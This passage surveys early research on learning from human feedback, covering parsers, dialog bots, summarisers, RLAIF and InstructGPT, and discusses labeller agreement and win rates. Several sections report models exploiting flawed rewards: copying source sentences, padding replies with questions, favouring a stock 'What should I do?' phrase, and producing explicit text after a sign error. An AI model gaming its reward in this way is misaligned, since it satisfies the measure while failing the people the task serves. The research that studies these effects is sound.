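Nine users checked 995 queries and found 531 entirely correct. The parser had started with 2,000 correct question–query pairs and an F1 score of 57.5 (a measure that combines how many questions it answers correctly with how many of its answers are correct). Training it further to imitate the 531 correct queries raised the score by 0.3, which was not statistically significant. The best method also used the partly correct queries. It applied each user judgement to the tokens behind the statement being judged, and raised the score by 1.0. When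 asked about the closest florist in Manchester, the original parser searched for land in retail use, while the retrained parser searched for florists. Wrong labels of this sort accounted for 90% of the errors that the feedback corrected.

The one-point gain was small, but it came from a small dataset. The researchers repeated the experiment with 22,765 queries and simulated users who compared each query with the correct one without error. The gain rose to 7.0 points. Imitating the fully correct queries accounted for 5.8 points of this, so at this scale most of the benefit came from having more good examples, and about a point came from learning from partly incorrect queries.

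Iyer and colleagues had improved a parser with users' verdicts in 2017, but experts rewrote the queries that users rejected. Lawrence and Riezler's parser learned from such verdicts alone, so it is the earliest clear case of reinforcement learning from human feedback in language understanding.

### Signals in conversation

Users seldom stop to rate a chatbot, so Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of approval in what users typed. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. Their reward combined the sentiment of the user's messages, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, laughter (a count of "ha"), and how closely the bot's reply matched the meaning of the user's message. They added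 a bonus for asking questions, which did not depend on how the user responded.

The bots learned from this fixed record and talked to no one during training. This is risky because a bot can't find out which of its replies are bad without trying them, and it tends to overrate replies that the record doesn't cover. To guard against this, Jaques and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the pretrained model, as RLHF later did. Without the penalty, one bot asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With it, the bots wrote recognisable English and became more polite and cheerful.

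Ninety paid workers then chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The bots with the penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7 in total, and those without it scored between 10.6 and 11.9. According to a footnote, the trained bots drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model they started from, but did not get better ratings for quality. The penalty therefore prevented much damage, but the reward left out much of what makes a conversation good.

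The researchers also trained bots on one signal at a time. The bot trained on user sentiment was rated best, with a total of 15.4, compared with 13.0 for one trained on users' explicit votes. The margins of error overlap, but votes had the obvious weakness that users rarely cast them, even when instructed to.

### A learned reward for summaries

By 2019, researchers were training summarisers with reinforcement learning, usually with ROUGE as the reward. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether good summaries of an article get higher ROUGE scores than bad ones. It used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, and five people had rated each summary. The simplest version of ROUGE had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. More than half of the summaries that scored well on it were not good according to the human ratings.

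They then trained a model to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a human-written reference. The best version, which turned the ratings into pairs and learned from those with the Bradley–Terry formula, reached a correlation of 0.51. Fitting the ratings directly gave 0.49, so the training method mattered much less than having human judgements at all.

Böhm and colleagues tested whether a better reward led to better summaries by replacing an existing summariser's ROUGE reward with the learned one. Three readers compared the two systems' summaries of 20 articles. The new summaries averaged 2.20 out of 3, against 1.75 for the old ones, and were rated higher on 75% of the articles, though their ROUGE scores were slightly lower. The test was small, and the researchers had also limited the length of the new summaries. The learned reward affected only which sentences the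 system selected from the article, and a separate network rephrased them. That network could still introduce errors, and in one summary it credited a boxer with his opponent's promise to be on time.

### Style from 5,000 comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put together the method that is now standard. They started from GPT-2, a pretrained OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, fitted a reward model to human choices, and trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, because they found it hard to give consistent marks. The reward model predicts the probability of choosing output b as

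exp(r_b) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

With only two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the four rewards are 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0, the labeller has a 49% chance of choosing the first output.

The first tasks were about style. The model continued a passage from a novel, and labellers chose the happiest continuation or, in a separate trial, the most vividly descriptive one. After training on 5,000 of these choices, other labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. The model trained for happiness also beat one trained against an automatic sentiment classifier, which had learned from Amazon reviews, in 77% of cases. The classifier's score for positive sentiment evidently did not match what people meant by a happy passage in a story.

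The instructions told labellers never to choose sexually explicit text, even if it was cheerful. One night, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while still keeping the policy close to natural language. By morning, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the opening passage. The reward model had clearly learned the labellers' rule against such text, and the policy could be trained either to follow it or to break it.

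### Why the summarisers copied

Ziegler and colleagues also applied the method to summarisation, using 60,000 labels for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. The researchers found this worrying because the model was copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries, choosing them in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

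Part of the explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down information that did not appear in the source, and said nothing against copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copied sentences were true, so labellers chose them and training made them more common. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset by hand:

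| Model | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The model that began with supervised fine-tuning copied far less, at 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, but it often swapped names or merged sentences into false ones. The labellers had good reason to prefer a dull but true copy to a fluent summary that was false.

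Labellers also preferred copies to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many labellers were using copying as a shortcut. It takes seconds to see that a sentence comes straight from the article, and much longer to decide whether a paraphrase is faithful. Agreement rates fit this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, two labellers chose the same summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with 38% for a labeller and a researcher and 61% for two researchers. On the happiness task, labellers agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other. The samples were small, but this pattern would be expected if the labellers shared a rule for judging summaries that the researchers did not.

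More labels would not have corrected a rule that the labellers shared. A count of copied sentences revealed the problem, which the win rates could not show because the final judges came from the same pool of labellers and followed the same instructions.

Collecting new labels continuously while the policy trained made matters worse, because a careless labeller's choices could enter the reward model before anyone noticed. The researchers concluded that label quality was the main limit on their results and planned to collect labels in batches. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 and also trained their labellers much more closely.

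## Blind comparisons of summaries

Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy because their labellers rewarded copying. In OpenAI's next attempt, published in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and took much more care over the labels. They also released their comparisons, and many later studies train or test on the same Reddit posts.

### The Reddit experiment

Some Reddit users add a short summary to their long posts, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 that came from forums a general reader could follow and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts they kept were about relationships. The researchers trained supervised models with up to 13 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries, then used human feedback to train two more models, with 1.3 and 6.7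 billion parameters.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches, instead of continuously as in 2019, and retrained the models between batches on all the labels collected so far. New labellers practised on a shared set of comparisons, where they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. In the main task, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed those who did worst.

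On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could label more comparisons.

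Labellers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model about 70% of the time.

Inconsistent judging pulls all such figures towards 50%. In these evaluations, two labellers agreed on 73% of pairs. They would agree about that often if each independently picked the better summary 84% of the time. A model that always wrote the better summary would then win only 84% of comparisons. This calculation is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but it suggests that the win rates of 61% and 70% understate the real leads.

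### Longer summaries, or better ones?

The feedback-trained models wrote close to the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can include more of the story. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. For the larger model, this rate was about 65%, a drop of about 5 percentage points. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

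Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage (how much of the important information they included), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Human feedback improved all four ratings, coverage most of all. Coherence was already high for every model. The larger feedback-trained model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

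One of the posts came from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentioned the date, the beach and the request for ideas. The feedback-trained model's summary added that this was his first ever date, that they were cycling there and that he was nervous. Of the qualities rated, coverage is the closest to relevance, since labellers judged whether someone who read only the summary would understand the situation. Extra length also helps coverage more directly than it helps the other qualities, so the length-adjusted win rate is the safer figure.

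The copying problem did not return. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger model's summaries appeared in the same order in the post, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. The feedback method was much the same as in 2019, so the better labels probably account for much of the improvement, although the models were larger and the training had changed in other ways.

### From Reddit to the news

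Stiennon and colleagues then gave the Reddit models news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* without further training. The human reference summaries were the "highlights" published with these articles. T5, a Google language model, had been fine-tuned on these highlights.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
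| 6.7-billion model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Published highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training on human feedback on posts about relationships evidently taught the model something about summaries in general. It nearly matched a model trained on news, though its summaries were only a little over half as long.

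The bottom row shows that the first three sentences of the article beat every system and the human-written reference highlights, so these results cannot support a claim to have reached human quality. Length explained part of the difference, but after adjusting for it, the three sentences still scored slightly higher than the highlights. The researchers checked 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labellers had rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, they contained information that was not in the article. The labellers had judged sensibly, and the problem was the references, which much of the field was using both to train and to score summarisers.

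### ROUGE and the reward model against human choices

ROUGE depends on those references, so its agreement with human readers needs testing. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked how often various judges preferred the same summary as a labeller. Choosing at random would produce agreement 50% of the time.

| Summaries being compared | Another labeller (%) | Reward model, 6.7 billion (%) | ROUGE (%) | Always choosing the longer (%) |
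|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion supervised model | 68.6 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion supervised model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion feedback-trained model | 60.4 | 62.3 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| News, 6.7-billion supervised model | 66.9 | 66.5 | 55.2 | 62.4 |

The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other. ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences slightly better than chance on the supervised models' summaries, but no better than chance on the higher-quality summaries from the feedback-trained model. On news, always choosing the longer summary did almost as well as the reward model, which had not been trained on news comparisons. Some of the reward model's success there may therefore come from favouring longer summaries.

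ROUGE also makes a poor training target. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of samples grew, human preference for the selected summaries peaked early and at a low level. Selecting with a reward model gave better summaries, though reward models also fail when training optimises too strongly for their scores.

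The researchers also tested what the reward models had learned. When they swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person cheated or apologised, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It also scored summaries higher after labellers had edited to improve them 83% of the time, while other people preferred the edited versions 84% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score if it had "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Most of its training posts did ask for advice, so it had presumably learned the phrase as a sign of a good summary.

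ROUGE agrees better with human raters when it ranks whole systems, because the accidents of wording in single summaries average out. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared it with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For relevance on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, tau was 0.72, which means that ROUGE-L and the human raters put about 86% of the pairs of systems in the same order. For faithfulness on BBC articles, it was −0.27. Raters had judged only 37% of the BBC reference summaries faithful to the article, so resembling them was poor evidence that a summary was faithful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the references with summaries by paid writers, the correlation improved greatly. ROUGE's agreement with human raters therefore depends heavily on who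 wrote the references, but even good references would not help it much in choosing between two decent summaries of the same text.

### Comparisons against better demonstrations

Training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford the obvious control, a supervised model trained on excellent summaries that took the same amount of labeller time to write.

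This is a serious gap because the difference between the supervised and feedback-trained models could come from the method or from the quality of the human work in the training data. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, while the feedback-trained models also learned from the judgements of carefully trained labellers.

A year later, much of the same team supplied part of the missing control. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the Reddit summaries were often poor, and had the same trained labellers produce both written summaries and comparisons for passages from novels. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained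 on 20,000 written summaries.

Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect. Writing 10,000 summaries and making 10,000 comparisons took labellers about as long as writing 13,300 summaries, so the winning model had used a third less labeller time than the other model. At first, an additional written summary helped the model about as much as an additional comparison. Comparisons became more useful once the model was competent and further summaries were bringing diminishing returns.

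This is better evidence for RLHF than the 2020 headline figures, because it holds the labellers constant and counts their time. But it covers only one model size and one task, and it excludes researchers' labour and computing costs.

### Summarising a book that the labeller has not read

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, but has to read a whole novel to compare two summaries of it. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback on whole books in the straightforward way would have cost more than 50 times as much per example, so they divided the task instead.

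A fixed program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joins neighbouring summaries and the model summarises those, repeating this until one summary is left. Each round shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of ten, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at every level, but they judged each one only against the passage or joined summaries it was based on, which were always short enough to read. The same model, a version of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters, wrote the summaries at all levels.

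For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's pretraining data had been collected. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries were still much better on average. For the largest model, reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised training, though it used much more data in this comparison.

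Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Dividing the task caused some mistakes, because the model could see only one piece of the story at a time. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, without the rest of the chapter, reported a proposal of marriage. A clue in a detective story that matters only 200 pages later is likely to be left out in the first round, and nobody judging the higher levels would know that it was missing. Errors also accumulated from one level to the next, so summaries of whole books scored lower than those of any single step. Training on the higher levels was no better than training on the first section of each book.

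People can supervise a summary that they could not judge unaided, as long as the task splits into parts that make sense separately, which is only partly true of novels.

### Written corrections

A comparison gives the model very little information about what was wrong with the losing summary, while a sentence of criticism, such as "this leaves out why she quit the job", gives much more. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried to use such criticism directly.

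The researchers had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, summarise 100 Reddit posts, and they wrote a comment on each summary. InstructGPT then used the comment to produce 20 revisions of each summary. A separate model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, picked the revision closest to the comment. The researchers reasoned that criticism often describes what a better summary would contain. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions with supervised learning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

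On 100 new posts, human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on revisions to the posters' own 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The figure was 19% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning and 35% for InstructGPT. The most informative comparison is with GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts, without human comments, which reached 44%. Judges preferred the revision-trained model's summaries to this second model's 57% of the time, again with a standard error of 5 points. The comments probably helped, but the test was too small to establish this, and most of the improvement over GPT-3 without fine-tuning came from imitating a model that was already better at the task.

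The revisions give clearer evidence, since 72% of them incorporated at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised its drafts without seeing a comment. Only the largest models could revise text from feedback reliably enough to be useful. In a simpler test, where models had to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter versions succeeded a little over a third of the time and the smallest almost never did.

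### A language model as the labeller

A language model that can act on criticism may also be able to choose between summaries. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with a model and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared RLAIF with RLHF on the Reddit data in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

The labeller was the large version of PaLM 2, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. It read a post and two summaries, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave the probability that each summary was better. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these probabilities and used it to train the smallest PaLM 2 model.

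Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the supervised model 71% of the time. For the model trained on the original human labels, the figure was 73%. When judges compared the two directly, they preferred each half the time. Both models wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but judges still preferred them after a correction for length. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

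The model's labels matched the human ones 78% of the time, measured only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the 2020 study, but the confident pairs are easier to judge, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is as good as a person. The training result is stronger evidence because people judged new summaries.

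The labels did not need to be very good. When the smallest PaLM 2 did the labelling, agreement with people fell to 63%, yet judges still preferred the trained model to the supervised one 68% of the time. This is probably because random errors mostly cancel out, as they do with human labellers. Using this small labeller to provide the reward directly worked better still. The labeller assigns each new summary a probability for every mark from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average mark weighted by these probabilities. A 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8, for example, give a reward of 7.4. Judges preferred the model trained this way to the one trained through a separate reward model in 60% of comparisons. The direct method also avoids relying on a reward model that goes out of date as the policy's writing changes.

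The two kinds of label may lead to different mistakes. One summary from the model trained on human labels gave the writer's age as 20, which the post never mentioned. Several from the model trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had asked nothing like it. This resembles the stock question that the 2020 reward model had overvalued. In a small blind test on 70 posts, however, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

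Short posts about everyday life are about the easiest material for a model to label in place of a person, because the model was trained on many of them and the text contains everything it needs. The researchers recommend trained human experts for medicine and law.

### News summaries and readers' tastes

By 2023, general assistants had largely overtaken systems built only for summaries. Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers rate news summaries from ten models. Given only an instruction, the smallest of OpenAI's instruction-trained models, thought to have 350 million parameters, scored 4.02 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The ordinary GPT-3, 500 times as large, scored 2.65 and 3.50, and often added irrelevant text after its summary.

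The study can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of other kinds of training, so the result is weaker support for human feedback than it looks. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained these models, and Zhang and colleagues list good supervised data and training on many tasks as equally possible causes. Much of the gap also closed when the researchers gave the ordinary GPT-3 five example summaries first. Its scores rose to 3.95 and 4.34, close to the 4.13 and 4.49 of the instruction-trained model of the same size. The large model could already summarise, and mostly lacked a clear indication of what the person wanted. That fits the claim that further training makes answers more relevant, whichever part of the training is responsible.

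Because the published reference summaries were so bad, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 an article to write new ones of about 50 words. Six people then compared these with summaries of the same length from the best instruction-trained model, without knowing which was which. Overall, they liked the two equally, though the styles were quite different. The average run of text copied from the article was about 12 words long in the model's summaries and about 2 in the writers'.

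Although the overall result was a tie, individual judges had steady preferences for one style or the other, and agreement between them was barely above chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect). One judge, who had also written some of the summaries, paraphrased freely when writing but chose the model's more literal summaries 57% of the time. A supervised model trained on this person's summaries would learn to paraphrase, while a reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour copied phrases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that feedback methods may benefit from this difference, though they did not test it.

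Once summaries are this good, which one is better depends on the reader. The researchers thought that tests on single news articles might be near their limit, and that judges would agree only if the summary had a definite purpose.

### When no person makes the comparison

Human judges have become less common in research on summaries. Rafailov and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4 to judge summaries, and Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as a complement to human feedback or a replacement for it where human labels are scarce, costly or inconsistent.

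Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, went further and used automatic scores for both training and testing. They trained a model to summarise conversations between several people, in Chinese customer service and in English chat messages, where a common error is to credit one speaker with another's promise. The model first learned to reason about who had said and meant what, from examples generated by a larger model. It then trained with GRPO on a reward with four parts:

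| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the reference summary (BERTScore) | 1 |
| Word overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE) | 0.5 |
| Closeness to the reference summary's length | 0.3 |
| A model's score for coverage, inference, faithfulness and conciseness | 1 |

Nearly two thirds of the weight therefore goes to similarity to a reference, and the rest goes to a model's score. Mei and colleagues used a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of human raters, citing evidence that it is as reliable as human annotators. An automatic checker counted how many of each summary's claims the conversation supported. The new method roughly matched strong rivals on ROUGE and BERTScore, and on the English chats it did clearly better on faithfulness and on the reward model's preferences. The faithfulness result is useful because the checker compares each claim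 with the conversation itself. The preference result is weaker evidence because it uses one model of human preferences to score a system trained partly on another.

The term RLHF is now used more broadly. Gulla, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *NorwAI's Large Language Models*, use it for training a Norwegian news summariser with 3 billion parameters, although no one compared summaries to produce the reward. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the model's summary and a reference, as measured by NorBERT, a Norwegian language model. The references were machine translations of the same CNN and *Daily Mail* highlights that labellers had found inadequate in 2020.

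After this training, the summariser's ROUGE-L score rose from 19.1 to 21.6 and its BLEU score from 2.6 to 5.4. Both scores measure resemblance to the reference, which the reward also measured, so the increase shows that the optimisation worked but not whether readers would prefer the new summaries. By the usual definition, this is reinforcement learning with an automatic reward, which summarisation researchers were already using before 2019, but with a better measure of similarity than ROUGE.

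Gulla and colleagues do report a blind test, in which evaluators at the media company Schibsted rated summaries of 51 news articles. Summaries by a NorwAI model got a higher average rating than those by either GPT-4 or the company's own journalists. However, this was a different, much larger model, and its developers had trained it on written instructions and answers, without reinforcement learning of either kind.

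## Blind comparisons of answers to open requests and in conversation

A labeller judging a summary can check it against the source text. Someone judging a slogan, a travel plan or a reply to an awkward email has no such text and must also guess what the requester wanted. The best-known early test of RLHF on such requests used InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 and Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. Better models replaced them long ago, but the study is still useful because people judged the answers and recorded several qualities separately.

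### Labellers, prompts and uses

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened applicants on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts. Nineteen labellers later filled in a survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

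Each stage of training had its own set of prompts. Some came from the labellers and the rest from OpenAI's customers.

| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers did with each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

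Writing of various kinds made up 45.6% of the customers' requests, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6%, summarisation 4.2% and classification 3.5%. InstructGPT therefore provides evidence mostly about single written requests and only a little about conversation. More than 96% of the data was in English.

Labellers had not written the customers' prompts and could not see what the answers were for. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer the customer's intention and skip prompts that were too unclear, and acknowledge that the labellers may sometimes have guessed wrong. The instructions for the final evaluation come close to defining relevance, describing a helpful output as one that answers the question the person meant to ask, even if they put it badly, and doesn't ramble or repeat the question.

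These instructions also put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, whereas labellers had put helpfulness first when producing the training data. The standard used to evaluate the models therefore differed slightly from the one used to train them.

### Four measures of a relevant answer

Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, though both models have 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the same GPT-3 model. All the test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training.

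Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, the same rate as in the 2020 summary experiment. The rough calculation for those summaries gave a maximum win rate of about 84% for a model that always wrote the better text, so 85% is about as high a win rate as labellers who disagree this often are likely to give.

But GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often didn't attempt the task. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, as though continuing a list of writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, but labellers also found that, across the test set, InstructGPT failed to attempt the right task less often than GPT-3.

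To make the comparison fairer, Ouyang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 an introductory prompt containing examples of instructions and good answers. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the reward model's scores were used to choose between their attempts. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% against GPT-3 with this prompt. Some of the original lead therefore came from GPT-3 failing to treat the input as a request, which a good prompt can fix without any training.

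The comparison may also have been unfair to GPT-3 because customers had written the test prompts for instruction-following models. The researchers repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result.

InstructGPT also followed stated constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs. About a quarter of the prompts used for the reward model contained such a constraint, so labellers had many chances to reward answers that followed one. The models still did worse when a prompt combined several constraints or specified an exact number of sentences.

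Some tasks, such as summarising a document or answering questions about it, require the model to use only the information in the prompt. On these tasks, which made up about 12% of the test prompts, GPT-3 added information that wasn't there in 41% of its outputs, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. Invented details make an answer less relevant because they aren't part of what the person asked about. Judging whether a detail is invented is also less subjective than judging overall preference, since a labeller can look for the detail in the prompt.

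An answer can do well on all of these measures and still be unhelpful. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a list of factors and several possible outcomes, prefaced by a claim that nobody could predict the result accurately, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect that they caused this hedging by telling labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims, which trained the reward model to score hedged answers more highly.

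### How much came from demonstrations

InstructGPT was trained with supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so comparing it with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of both. Labellers ranked the models trained on comparisons first, followed by the model trained only on demonstrations, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 without them. The study's best single measure of what training on preferences added is InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the largest demonstration-only model.

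The 73% figure probably overstates the benefit of training on comparisons. The demonstration-only model learned from 1,430 customer prompts and the reward model from 26,584, and the test prompts also came from customers. Part of the 73% may reflect more training on the kinds of requests people really send. The 2021 experiment with summaries of novels better separated this effect from the benefit of comparisons, because the same labellers supplied both demonstrations and comparisons for the same task.

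Preference training seems to have increased the rate of invented facts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced the models in January 2022, reports rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the demonstration-only model and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, but either figure is at least twice the demonstration-only model's rate. The reinforcement learning started from a slightly different supervised model, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison.

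Length may explain some of the gap. The labellers' example answers averaged only 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, and a model that learns to answer briefly has fewer chances to make things up. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest that the demonstration-only model's low rate of toxic text could reflect very short or degenerate outputs. Labellers still preferred the model that made more things up, so a higher win rate doesn't show that a model makes things up less often.

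Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. It caused some losses in performance on public datasets. Mixing pretraining text back in reduced these losses but did not eliminate them.

### Instructions from public datasets

By 2022, models could also be taught to follow instructions using FLAN and T0, two collections of existing research datasets for tasks such as question answering, sentiment and entailment, with a plain-language instruction attached to each example. They contained far more data than OpenAI's labellers could write. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and used the reward model to pick the best version of each resulting model.

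On customers' requests, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, but worse than the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap to the public datasets, whose tasks differ from what customers ask for and whose inputs are less varied. Since the small set of demonstrations also beat both collections, the result mostly supports collecting the right prompts and offers little evidence about comparisons as a form of feedback.

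### Labellers who supplied no training data

If the same people train a model and judge it, the model may just have learned their habits, as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers had learned to copy. The InstructGPT researchers therefore hired another group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to judge outputs but not produce training data. This group had similar preferences and still preferred the outputs of all the InstructGPT models to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

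In another check, the researchers divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out, so the preferences were evidently not peculiar to a few individuals. However, both checks drew on people from much the same labour market, and the labellers who supplied no training data did not write the prompts, so neither check established whether the customers would have agreed.

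OpenAI made models of this family the default on its API in January 2022, so customers did get them. The public versions differed slightly from those in the paper. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on an AI research forum, OpenAI trained the API models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on the same human feedback by a similar method that was not technically RLHF. People's experience of those models is therefore evidence about training on human feedback in general, rather than about PPO.

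### Conversation

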